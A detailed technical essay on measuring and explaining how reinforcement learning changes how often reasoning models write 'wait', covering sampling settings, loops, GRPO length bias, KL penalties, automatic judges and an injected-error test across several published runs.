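Liu and colleagues printed a DeepSeek-V3-Base response containing "Wait, I'm overthinking", yet DeepSeek described "wait" as nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training. The word was probably present but rare. Liu and colleagues sampled at least 4,000 responses, and one printed example shows only that the word occurred at least once. The prompt doesn't explain the difference, because both teams used DeepSeek's template.

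Such rare use would also be easy to miss in DeepSeek's figure. At 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, 512 responses of 500 tokens each would contain "wait" about 13 times, which is less than 1% of the height of the axis. But a batch of 8,192 responses of the same length would contain it about 200 times, enough to be visible.

The results for DAPO are harder to reconcile. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO algorithm. The team quotes a response in which the model wrote "Wait, let me double check..." and then changed a correct result to a wrong one. But Kou and colleagues report that the released DAPO model, which started from the same base model, writes "wait" less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens.

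Rarity alone could again explain this. At 0.005 per 1,000 tokens, the word would occur once in 200,000 tokens. The released model's responses to AIME problems average about 7,900 tokens, so about one in 25 would contain it if the rate were the same on those problems. Qwen Pilot monitored responses during training, when a model produces very many of them, and could easily have come across an example.

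The two models may also differ, because Qwen Pilot trained its own and a second run of a recipe can produce different writing patterns. Kou and colleagues found only a few matches in the released model, and none of them began a sentence, whereas the quoted "Wait" does.

Sampling settings may also have kept the word out of the outputs. Kou and colleagues sampled the released DAPO model with top-p set to 0.7, which means that at each step only the most likely tokens are kept, until their probabilities add up to at least 70%. For example, if the next token is "However" with a probability of 50%, "So" with 30% and "Wait" with 5%, the first two already exceed 70%. The model can then never write "Wait" there, although it would do so once in twenty attempts without the cutoff.

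Resampling the released model without this cut would show how much the setting matters. Counting "wait" in all of Qwen Pilot's training responses would show whether its model uses the word more. The quotation is good evidence that DAPO training can produce a model that writes the phrase, but not that the model writes it often. Kou and colleagues likewise consider the "wait a moment" in the original DAPO report an isolated case.

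### Prompt templates

The prompt template can determine whether a base model solves a problem at all. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with DeepSeek's template, 50.6% with Qwen's own template, and 69.0% with no template. A model that isn't working through a problem has little to recheck, so a reflection count taken with DeepSeek's template would reveal little about how often the model reflects with Qwen's template or with none.

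Examples in the prompt can nearly eliminate a word the model otherwise uses often. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Kou and colleagues found that "wait" rose from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens between the Olmo 3 base model and the final zero-RL model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions, they used the official prompt, which includes five worked examples, and the rate was only 0.03 for the base model and 0.22 for the final one.

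The Olmo models were probably imitating the style of the worked examples. The questions, which came from physics, chemistry, biology and engineering, are probably not the main reason the counts disagree, because a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek's traces wrote "wait" 4.10 times per 1,000 tokens on the same questions with the same prompt.

This also complicates the test of whether reinforcement learning introduced "wait", because a base model that seems to lack the word under one prompt may use it under another. On MMLU-Pro, the Olmo 3 base model falls below the 0.05 threshold and the final model exceeds it, so reinforcement learning could appear to have introduced "wait" even though the base model uses it constantly on other problems.

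### Temperature

Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer. If a model chooses between "wait", with probability *p*, and one alternative, then at temperature *T* the probability of "wait" becomes

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces a probability of 1% to about 0.05% and raises a probability of 90% to about 97.5%. The same change can therefore make a word rarer in one model and more common in another.

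This fits two results that otherwise seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found more reflection in base models at higher temperatures, which is expected if reflection words are usually unlikely choices. Kou and colleagues found the opposite in the final Olmo 3 zero-RL model, where "wait" is often a likely choice. That model wrote "wait" 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, while the base model's rate hardly changed, at 4.9 and 5.1. Reinforcement learning therefore appears to have multiplied the rate by about 2.5 at a temperature of 1.0 and by about 15 at 0.6.

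The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. At step 400 of the same run, the rate was already 1.58 times that of the base model. The ratio was 1.55 when the model always chose the most likely token, 1.43 when the rate was measured per sentence instead of per token, and 1.70 when Kou and colleagues counted only finished responses.

### Loops and cut-off responses

At 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, about one token in 13 is "wait", far too many for ordinary reasoning. The likely cause is looping, in which a model repeats a phrase until it reaches the length limit. At a temperature of 0.6, 29.1% of the final Olmo 3 model's responses reached the limit, compared with 17.8% of the base model's. Even at a temperature of 1.0, about a fifth of the final model's uses of "wait" continued a chain such as "Wait, wait".

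Lower temperatures make loops harder to leave. If a model has a 90% chance of continuing a loop after each repetition at a temperature of 1, the loop lasts about 10 repetitions on average. At a temperature of 0.6, that chance rises to 97.5%, and the average rises to about 40 repetitions.

A single response stuck in a loop can dominate a count. Suppose that 99 responses contain 2,000 tokens each and use "wait" 5 times per 1,000 tokens. One more response repeats "wait," until it reaches a limit of 8,192 tokens. If the word and the comma are separate tokens, this response adds about 4,100 occurrences to the 990 in the others, and the overall rate rises from 5 to almost 25 per 1,000 tokens.

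Loops also explain how a rate can appear to rise and fall at the same time. DeepScaleR is a small model trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Kou and colleagues found that its use of "wait" fell over all responses but rose over finished ones. Their figures for the Qwen3.5 models, which compare each base model with its released version, show how large the difference can be:

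| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, all responses | Finished responses only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 5.04 to 4.15 | 3.65 to 4.07 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.96 to 1.83 | 2.21 to 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.15 to 3.82 | 1.18 to 1.68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.93 to 2.94 | 0.97 to 1.43 |

DeepScaleR's starting model wrote "wait" much more often in unfinished responses than in finished ones. If unfinished responses made up 30% of its tokens, their rate must have been about 8.3 for the overall rate to be 5.04. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* examined the same model on AIME problems and found that wrong answers were longer and contained more reflection words than correct ones. It also describes repetitive loops of "wait".

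A response that never reaches an answer earns no reward for accuracy, so reinforcement learning discourages loops that keep the model from answering. By the end of DeepScaleR's training, the two rates were almost equal, at 4.15 and 4.07. The fall over all responses therefore probably means the model got stuck less often, not that it used the word less in ordinary reasoning.

Counting only finished responses has its own bias, because training changes which responses finish. The trained model probably finishes some difficult problems that the starting model could not, so only its count includes them. Long solutions to difficult problems may contain more "wait" per token, and that alone could raise the rate from 3.65 to 4.07. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models finish.

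The length limit can change the rate even when the model stays the same. Kou and colleagues tested one checkpoint, which they had fine-tuned to write "wait", under two limits. With 3,072 tokens, 46.8% of responses reached the limit and the rate was 7.55. With 8,192 tokens, 23.1% reached it, but the rate rose to 9.13. About 15% of responses looped under each limit, and the higher limit let the loops run longer, which may also have happened in DeepSeek's run. Among responses that finished within the limit, the rate fell from 7.07 to 6.32.

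Repetition also makes some of the published error margins too narrow. For QwQ-32B, Kou and colleagues give an interval of 4.34 to 4.49, calculated as if each occurrence of "wait" were independent. When they resample whole problems instead, to account for clusters of the word, the margin is about 0.4 on either side. With margins that wide, DeepScaleR's rise among finished responses could be sampling noise.

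### Automatic judges

Using another language model to identify reflection avoids the choice of keywords but introduces errors of its own. To measure them, Kou and colleagues took 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base model and a late checkpoint of the zero-RL run. They compared two automatic judges with the consensus of ten human annotators on whether each sentence revised earlier work. The percentages below are weighted to represent all the text from each checkpoint:

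| Labels | Base model | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revision became half as common according to the labels from the first judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but much more common according to the human labels. The second judge's labels agreed with the human ones. Most of the first judge's error came from labelling the base model's text, where it marked about a quarter of the text without revision as revision.

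Cohen's kappa, a standard check, would not have revealed the problem. It measures agreement between two sets of labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The unreliable judge scored 0.64 against the human labels, and the better judge scored 0.71. A judge can agree with people on most sentences and still get a trend wrong if its errors are concentrated at one checkpoint.

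The human result is also imprecise because it rests on only 60 sentences. The 95% interval for the late checkpoint runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, so revision probably became more common, but by an unknown amount. In an earlier audit of 59 sentences, the first judge's kappa was only 0.19, partly because revisions were rare in that sample. The annotators agreed on each label through discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed if they had labeled the sentences independently.

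The audit examined labels from a weaker model than GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels in the study by Zeng and colleagues were wrong. But those labels need the same check at the start and end of training before readers can trust the changes they show.

Judges may also use different definitions. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to count any reflection, including "considering alternative approaches", whereas Kou and colleagues counted a sentence only if it changed an earlier value, rejected an earlier statement or restarted a derivation. Checking a correct answer by another method would meet the first definition but not the second.

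GPT-4o-mini made clear mistakes even under its broad definition. One problem was to find the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. The response checked 496, which is not a multiple of 3, and then 492. GPT-4o-mini labelled this ordinary search as reflection. Liu and colleagues added a keyword check that removed such errors but made the count depend on a word list again.

### What a report of a rising word should include

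Other researchers can check a reported rise only if they know:

- the exact words and spellings counted
- the number of responses and tokens at each checkpoint, which allow anyone to convert a total into a rate
- the base model's count on the same problems with the same settings
- the prompt template, temperature, top-p setting and length limit
- the share of responses that reached the limit, with separate rates for finished responses
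- for an automatic judge, its instructions and its agreement with human labels at both ends of training

Publishing the sampled responses would be better still, because others could then recount them with a different word list or exclude the loops.

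## Why reinforcement learning multiplies the word in some runs and erases it in others

Even when counted the same way, "wait" can become more common in one reinforcement learning run and rarer in another. In the released zero-RL run of Olmo 3, the word became about 2.5 times as frequent. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own GRPO recipe, it became slightly less frequent, and in another of their experiments it disappeared. None of these runs rewarded or penalised the word directly, so the changes must come from how rewarding correct answers affects the words around those answers.

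### How a useless "wait" can earn a reward

GRPO converts the reward for each response into a number called the *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO gives every token in a solution that solution's advantage. In a correct solution, a "wait" that led the model to fix a mistake and a "wait" that didn't help both get about +1.73.

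The positive and negative advantages in a group add up to zero, so a word that is equally common in correct and wrong solutions gets no net push. If each correct solution contains "wait" three times and each wrong one contains it once, the pushes add up to about +6.9. If the counts are reversed, they add up to about −6.9. A word that occurs more often in one kind of solution than in the other gets a net push even if it didn't cause the success or failure.

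Across a whole benchmark, "wait" can look harmful because models write more reflection words on hard problems and also fail those problems more often. GRPO controls for difficulty by comparing solutions to the same problem.

### Why a rare word seldom takes off

Imagine a point in a solution where the model either writes "wait", with probability *p*, or carries on. Writing "wait" raises the chance of a correct answer by *d*. The model's overall chance of success is then a constant plus *pd*. Training does not change *p* directly. It changes an underlying score, the logit *z*, where *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The expected push on the logit is proportional to the slope of the success rate with respect to *z*:

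*p*(1 − *p*)*d*

This has the same form as the earlier model of how a reflection word spreads through a share of responses, applied here to a single choice of token. With *d* = 0.2, the push is about 0.002 when *p* is 0.01 and about 21 times larger, 0.042, when *p* is 0.3. The word is equally useful in both cases, but at *p* = 0.01 the model samples it too rarely for the reward to have much effect. In a group of eight solutions that each pass through one such point, the chance that none has "wait" there is 92% at *p* = 0.01 and 6% at *p* = 0.3.

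This illustration is not fitted to any of the runs. A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and an update at one point in a solution also changes its choices elsewhere.

When *d* is negative, training under the same formula pushes a common word down about 21 times as hard as a rare one, so a word that a model uses often can also disappear quickly.

Chance also works against rare words. In the group with two correct solutions out of eight, a "wait" that has no effect on success will be in a wrong solution three times out of four. The effects cancel on average, because each correct solution raises the word's probability three times as strongly as each wrong one lowers it. But if the word becomes rarer by chance, it appears in fewer later solutions and has fewer opportunities to be rewarded.

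*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of pattern in real training. Each time the model wrote a word such as "wait", "however" or "perhaps", the researchers recorded the probability it had given that word. Under standard GRPO, the low-probability uses gradually disappeared, and the model came to use these words mostly where they were already probable. The researchers attribute this to GRPO penalizing unlikely tokens in wrong answers too heavily.

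To test this, they shielded such tokens from part of the penalty. They presumed that tokens less than 2% as likely as the most likely token were noise, and left those unshielded. With Qwen3-14B-Base, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks reached 60.17%, 2.66 points above earlier methods. The shield covers any moderately unlikely token, so the gain can't be credited to "wait" in particular.

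This result is compatible with a rising count. A word can become more frequent overall even if training removes its unlikely uses, as long as training also makes it more probable where it was already common.

Many recipes also limit how much one batch of solutions can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token can go from 1% to 1.2%, or from 30% to 36%, before further increases stop counting. Some developers raise the limit on increases but not the one on decreases, a change known as "clip-higher". According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), this lets low-probability tokens increase more freely. DAPO introduced this change, but "wait" stayed almost absent from its model. A higher limit evidently doesn't help much if the model almost never writes the word.

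### Length bias

The usual form of GRPO also divides the push on each token by the length of the response. Liu and colleagues showed that this favours long wrong answers over short ones, because each of their tokens is discouraged less. In the group of eight, each token of a 500-token wrong answer gets a push of −0.58/500, while each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer gets a push an eighth as strong. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

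Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. The second division gives extra weight to problems the model almost always solves or almost always fails. With that division, a correct solution has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but 1.00 if half the group is correct.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer as the reward rose in both runs, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. Five open-source implementations of PPO, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero, also divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not.

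Longer wrong answers would raise raw counts of "wait", and the bias could also raise its rate per token. Suppose the two correct solutions have 500 tokens and 2 instances of "wait" each, while the six wrong ones have 4,000 tokens and 20 instances each. If every token counts equally, the penalties on "wait" outweigh the rewards by 10 to 1. Dividing by length reduces that ratio to 1.25 to 1, so training discourages the word much less.

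The effect reverses when the correct solutions are long, because dividing by length then weakens their reward. This may be why weighting all tokens equally made responses longer in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

The bias may have helped make R1-Zero's responses longer, as Liu and colleagues suggest. The formula in the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit, so it doesn't show how the training code weighted individual tokens. The bias can't explain the rise in "wait" in Olmo 3 and MiMo, because their developers gave every token equal weight.

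### Runs that start from a model that writes "wait"

Kou and colleagues measured these rates on MATH-500:

| Run | Starting point | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Final rate relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 zero-RL, 7B | Base model | 4.9 to 12.4 | 2.5 |
| MiMo zero-RL, 7B | Base model | 4.95 to 6.62 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Fine-tuned model | 3.77 to 6.65 | 1.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fine-tuned model | 1.56 to 2.58 | 1.7 |
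| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Fine-tuned and preference-tuned model | 3.9 to 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | Fine-tuned and preference-tuned model | 4.5 to 4.2 | 0.9 |

In the Olmo 3 zero-RL run, the rate was about 7.8 at step 400, peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. The drop after the peak is probably real. When Kou and colleagues sampled the final model with six random seeds, the rate averaged 12.68 with a standard deviation of 1.55, so the peak was almost three standard deviations above that average.

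Ettinger and colleagues report that accuracy on AIME improved drastically in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. Most of the rise in "wait" therefore came after the fastest improvement.

The rate of "wait" also rose by the largest factor on the easiest problems. Among finished responses, it rose by a factor of about 1.5 on AIME 2024 (from 5.03 to 7.37), about 1.8 on the 2023 AMC, an easier competition (from 5.49 to 9.78), and 3.7 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Shared credit, which rewards useful and useless instances alike, fits this pattern better than the model learning to write "wait" mainly where a second look was worthwhile. That kind of learning might be expected to raise the rate most on harder problems. However, counting only finished responses leaves out many of the hardest AIME attempts, which may partly explain the difference between benchmarks.

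MiMo's increase was smaller and less certain. Kou and colleagues measured 76.4% accuracy for the zero-RL model, while *MiMo* (2025), the developers' own report, gives 93.6%. One likely reason is that they allowed 8,192 tokens per response, while the developers allowed 32,768. If the lower limit cut off many responses, the measured rate of "wait" includes unfinished text, which can contain loops of the word.

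Kou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning has little effect on the word's rate in Olmo 3. They are right to limit this conclusion to one model family, because the word became 1.8 times as frequent in MiMo-7B-RL and 1.7 times as frequent in Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model. MiMo's two runs started at different rates, 4.95 and 3.77, but ended at almost the same rate, 6.62 and 6.65. The training recipe and problems may favour a certain rate regardless of the starting point, but two runs are too few to show this.

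Fine-tuning may still explain why Olmo 3 Think changed so little. A fine-tuned model may already give "wait" a probability *p* close to 0 or 1 at most points, which makes the factor *p*(1 − *p*) small. But the two Olmo 3 runs also used different training problems. Ettinger and colleagues used only mathematics to train the zero-RL model that Kou and colleagues measured, but trained Olmo 3 Think on roughly equal amounts of mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, with another language model scoring the chat responses. Only part of Olmo 3 Think's training therefore involved the kind of problem on which Kou and colleagues counted "wait".

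### The KL penalty and a second recipe for Olmo 3

The KL penalty is an obvious suspect, because its purpose is to stop a model from changing too much. It subtracts from the training objective an amount proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. For a choice between "wait" and one alternative, with probability *q* of "wait" in the reference model and *p* in the trained one, the divergence is

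*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The KL penalty discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model during training. If training raises the probability of "wait" at some point in a response from 5% in the reference model to 30%, the KL divergence at that token is about 0.32. DeepSeek multiplied the divergence by 0.001 in the R1-Zero run, so the penalty would be about 0.0003. If writing "wait" there raises the chance of success by 0.2, the same change in probability increases expected success by 0.05, which is more than 150 times the penalty. The penalty applies at every token and can add up, but at this strength it would not stop a clearly useful word from spreading.

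DeepSeek updated the reference model every 400 steps, which weakened the penalty further. Even if the penalty had limited "wait" to doubling in each 400-step period, the word could have become about a thousand times as common after ten periods.

The penalty comes from an older kind of training in which a neural network, trained on the reference model's outputs, grades the responses. Liu and colleagues explain that this network is reliable only for text that resembles those outputs, so the model being trained must stay close to them. An automatic check of the final answer does not have this limitation, and many developers now omit the penalty. Zeng and colleagues kept it in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, but Ettinger and colleagues and the developers of MiMo left it out.

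Kou and colleagues tested the penalty by training the Olmo 3 base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe, once with a coefficient of 0.001 and once without a penalty. The table compares the rate of "wait" at step 400 with the base model's rate and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Recipe | All responses | Finished responses |
|---|---|---|
| Released Olmo 3 zero-RL, no penalty | 1.58 | 1.70 |
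| Kou and colleagues, no penalty | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.87) | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01) |
| Kou and colleagues, small penalty | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.04) | 1.13 (1.05 to 1.22) |

The first two runs started from the same weights and had no KL penalty, but the word became more common in one and less common in the other. Removing the penalty is therefore not enough to make the word more common.

The result with the small penalty is undetermined under the criteria Kou and colleagues set in advance. They would report an increase only if the whole interval was above 1.2, and no increase if the interval included 1 or was entirely below 1.2. The two measures also had to agree. The result for all responses counts as no increase, but the interval for finished responses excludes 1 and extends slightly past 1.2, so it meets neither condition.

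When all responses are counted, the rate stayed closer to the base model's with the penalty than without it, as expected if the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. But each version was run only once, and two runs with the same settings might differ by as much.

The comparison also ends early, at step 400, when the released run had covered only about a quarter of the distance from its starting rate to its peak. Kou and colleagues' recipe might have multiplied the word later, although at step 200 the word's rate had fallen to 0.82 times the base model's, compared with 1.24 times in the released run.

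### A "wait" that training erased

If a word only needs to be common when reinforcement learning begins in order to multiply, then teaching the word to a model that lacks it should be enough to make it spread during training. Kou and colleagues predicted this before testing it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They fine-tuned the model on 512 short, correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,", then trained it for 400 steps with their GRPO recipe. They also ran a version with only 64 solutions.

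The prediction was wrong. After fine-tuning on the 512 solutions, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, more often than most finished reasoning models do. After reinforcement learning, it did not write the word once in about 3.1 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

A control experiment replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the same solutions to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. Reinforcement learning also reduced this opener, to about 12% of its earlier rate. In the runs seeded with "Wait,", however, "Next," became 4.8 times as common. Reinforcement learning thus reduced whichever opener fine-tuning had made unusually frequent, but it reduced "wait" more.

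Cut-off responses offered a simple explanation. Under the limit of 3,072 tokens, 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses ran out of room and earned nothing. Training could have removed "wait" merely because it belonged to a long-winded style that rarely finished. Three further results bear on this:

| Solutions with "Wait," | Token limit | Responses cut off before RL | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after RL |
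|---|---|---|---|
| 512, finished responses only | 3,072 | 48.4% | 6.91 to 0 |
| 64, all responses | 3,072 | 18.5% | 1.60 to under 0.001 |
| 512, finished responses only | 8,192 | 23.3% | 7.45 to under 0.01 |

The last row is a control with a longer limit, for which Kou and colleagues used YaRN, a technique that lets a model handle longer text. They had decided beforehand to attribute the drop in "wait" to response length if at least half of the original rate remained, and to conclude that training penalised the word itself if less than a fifth did. Only about 0.03% of the original rate remained. Accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. In the matching run seeded with "Next," accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.6%, and by the end of training the model never wrote "wait".

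The control shows that the short limit was not responsible, but cut-off responses may still have contributed. Almost a quarter of responses still hit the longer limit at the start, and 18.6% did at the end. Counting only finished responses does not remove this effect, because penalizing "wait" in a failed response also makes the word less likely in other responses.

Kou and colleagues' measurements of the fine-tuned model allow a rough check. With the longer limit and YaRN, "wait" appeared about 5.7 times per 1,000 tokens in unfinished responses, compared with 7.5 in finished ones. But the unfinished responses were much longer, so they contained about 47 instances each on average, compared with about 28. They could have reduced the model's use of the word considerably if training weighted every token equally, but would have had little effect if it divided by response length.

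Another, less specific explanation is that reinforcement learning returned the model to its original style, which had no "wait". A model fine-tuned on 512 solutions can probably still write in that style. If the original style succeeded more often, training would have favored it and dropped whatever the fine-tuning had added. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with small models, training similarly settled on one format and largely abandoned the others. Consistent with this explanation, the seeded model finished at 77.6%, close to the roughly 74% that the same base model reached without seeding, and neither wrote "wait".

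DeepScaleR suggests that the amount or kind of fine-tuning matters. Its starting model also descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of full reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning did not erase "wait". In those traces, the word often comes before an actual check, whereas an opener added to sentence after sentence may have introduced nothing useful. The two runs also used different reinforcement learning recipes, so this comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the recipe, but applying Kou and colleagues' recipe to DeepScaleR's starting model would.

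### Causes that remain untested

The two recipes that multiplied "wait" from a base model both omit the KL penalty, weight tokens equally and raise the upper limit on probability increases. MiMo's developers kept the division by the standard deviation, while Ettinger and colleagues removed it, so the word can multiply with or without it. DAPO also has these three features, but the word was absent from the output of both its base model and the trained model. The recipe alone is therefore not enough, and the Olmo 3 comparison shows that a suitable base model isn't enough either.

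Recipes differ in how they treat groups in which every solution gets the same score. This could matter because the model learns nothing from these groups, and they become more common as accuracy improves. Ettinger and colleagues discard them and keep sampling until the batch is full again. MiMo's developers do much the same, though they also draw some problems from a pool of easy ones. Refilling batches this way gets more learning out of each step, so 400 steps may amount to more training under one recipe than under another.

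The choice of problems could change *d* itself. Before the Olmo 3 zero-RL run, Ettinger and colleagues removed every problem that the base model solved in all eight attempts. MiMo's developers removed those that a fine-tuned version of their model solved more than 90% of the time. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so rechecking can catch more of them, and "wait" may be more useful there. A generous length limit would also favor the word, since a response full of rechecking gets a reward only if it finishes. Ettinger and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens in the zero-RL run.

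Group size may also explain some of the difference. Larger groups make comparisons between solutions more reliable, so training should reward fewer useless words by luck. Kou and colleagues planned to vary the group size, the strength of the KL penalty and a penalty on length, all starting from a base model that already writes "wait". They completed only the two short runs with and without the KL penalty.

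Other researchers could use the released code and data to repeat the Olmo 3 run, changing one ingredient at a time. They would need to run each version at least twice, and each run would need about 2,000 steps to reach the point where the rate peaked.

Measuring *d* would take less compute. Researchers could stop a solution just before the model writes "wait", let it continue many times with the word and many times with the word blocked, and compare how often each set reaches the right answer. Liu and colleagues found that the finished R1-Zero's responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate, but they compared whole responses, and a model may reflect more when its solution is already going wrong. Restarting from the same point avoids this problem. Repeating the test at several checkpoints of both Olmo 3 recipes would show whether "wait" helped in the run where it became more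 common and hurt in the run where it did not.

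## Whether the word keeps its meaning as it becomes frequent

Reinforcement learning rewards every "wait" in a correct solution, including those that did nothing to make it correct. As the word becomes more common, it could therefore lose its connection with mistakes, and a trace with three times as many "waits" does not necessarily contain more reflection. Zeng and colleagues showed that models can check their work without using the usual keywords, but it is still unclear whether they can also write the keywords without checking anything.

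### Three explanations for a "wait"

A model might write "wait" because it has detected a mistake. Kou and colleagues call this account "honest report". On this view, the word becomes more common because training makes the model better at detecting mistakes.

The word might instead work as an instruction. Once "wait" is in the text, the model would go back over the last step, whether or not anything was wrong with it. Training would favour such a word if rechecking helps often enough. Kou and colleagues call such a word an operator, and they expected to find that "wait" works this way.

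Writing "wait" might also be an empty habit that training reinforced only because the word happened to appear in successful solutions. Kou and colleagues compare this with B. F. Skinner's 1948 work on "superstition" in pigeons. Skinner fed the birds at fixed intervals, and they began to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when the food arrived.

The accounts lead to different predictions:

| Account | After a mistake | After someone inserts "wait" behind a correct step |
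|---|---|---|
| Honest report | The word separates mistakes from correct steps better as it becomes more frequent | Little happens, because there is nothing to correct |
| Operator | The word becomes more common after correct steps too, and separates them no better | The model revises the step more often than after a neutral word |
| Ritual | The word has little to do with mistakes | Nothing happens |

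More than one account can be right. Detecting a mistake could lead the model to write "wait", which could make a recheck more likely. Other uses of the word in the same trace could have no effect.

### The injected-error test

Kou and colleagues take a series of correct solution steps and make a copy with one arithmetic error. The original might end with "12 × 15 = 180" and the copy with "12 × 15 = 170". A checkpoint continues both versions, and software records whether "wait" appears within the next two sentences, so no person or language model has to judge whether the continuation counts as reflection.

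The *hit rate* is the share of versions with an error after which the word appears. The *false-alarm rate* is the same share for versions without an error. A model that wrote "wait" more often everywhere would raise both, so neither rate is enough by itself. Kou and colleagues combine them with two formulas from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

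The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity *d′* (unrelated to the *d* of the previous section) measures how well the word "wait" separates mistakes from correct steps, and it is 0 if the word is equally common after both. The criterion *c* is high if the model rarely writes "wait" after either version, and it falls as the model writes the word more often.

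In the Olmo 3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the versions with an error and 19.9% of those without. These shares have *z* values of −0.073 and −0.845, which give a *d′* of 0.77 and a *c* of 0.46. By the end of the released zero-RL run, the shares had risen to 73.7% and 25.4%. The *z* values were then 0.634 and −0.662, giving a *d′* of about 1.3 (Kou and colleagues report 1.29) and a *c* of 0.01.

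The model therefore became more likely to write "wait", but also more selective about where it did so. If *d′* had stayed at 0.77 while the hit rate rose to 73.7%, the false-alarm rate would have reached about 45% instead of 25.4%.

This result contradicts the prediction that Kou and colleagues registered before the main experiments. They expected linguistic bleaching, the loss of a word's original meaning as people use it more, which would have produced more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity. The result fits honest report better, although that alone doesn't explain why false alarms also rose. It also rules out the idea that "wait" is unrelated to mistakes, at least for the errors in this test.

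The gain in sensitivity may have little to do with the word. Over the same run, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 52% to 85%, and a model that is better at mathematics should find it easier to spot a wrong sum. The test also used simple errors that someone else had put into the text. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, since whatever led it to make them may also lead it to accept them. The test doesn't measure how often "wait" follows a mistaken assumption or a badly chosen method.

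### Little change after fine-tuning

Kou and colleagues also ran the test on models that had gone through fine-tuning and preference tuning before reinforcement learning. For these they report the results for any revision word, including "hmm" and "actually", and not for "wait" alone. The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from their values of *d′* and *c*:

| Run | *d′* | *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
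|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 zero-RL, 7B | 0.57 to 1.09 | 0.11 to −0.24 | 57% to 78% | 35% to 38% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 0.82 to 1.02 | −0.14 to −0.19 | 71% to 76% | 39% to 37% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | 0.97 to 0.86 | −0.20 to −0.05 | 75% to 68% | 39% to 35% |

Reinforcement learning changed the hit rate by 21 points in the zero-RL run. In the other two runs, the hit rate changed by only 5 to 7 points, and in opposite directions. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would also become more likely to write revision words, but it became slightly less likely to.

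The fine-tuned models started close to where the zero-RL model ended. This fits the idea that fine-tuning had left reinforcement learning little to change, although the training problems also differed.

### A shorter "wait"

The form of the word changed more than its link with errors. The share of instances written as "Wait,", with a capital letter and a comma, fell from 88.9% in the Olmo 3 base model to 37.5% by the end of the zero-RL run. The model increasingly dropped the comma, as in "Wait no" and "Wait let me". Most of this change came between steps 1,000 and 1,900, when the word's rate was also near its peak.

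After training, sentences that began with "wait" averaged 6.1 words, down from 11.8. The share of instances that continued a chain such as "Wait, wait" rose from about 12% to 21%. The word opened a sentence in almost 90% of instances both before and after training.

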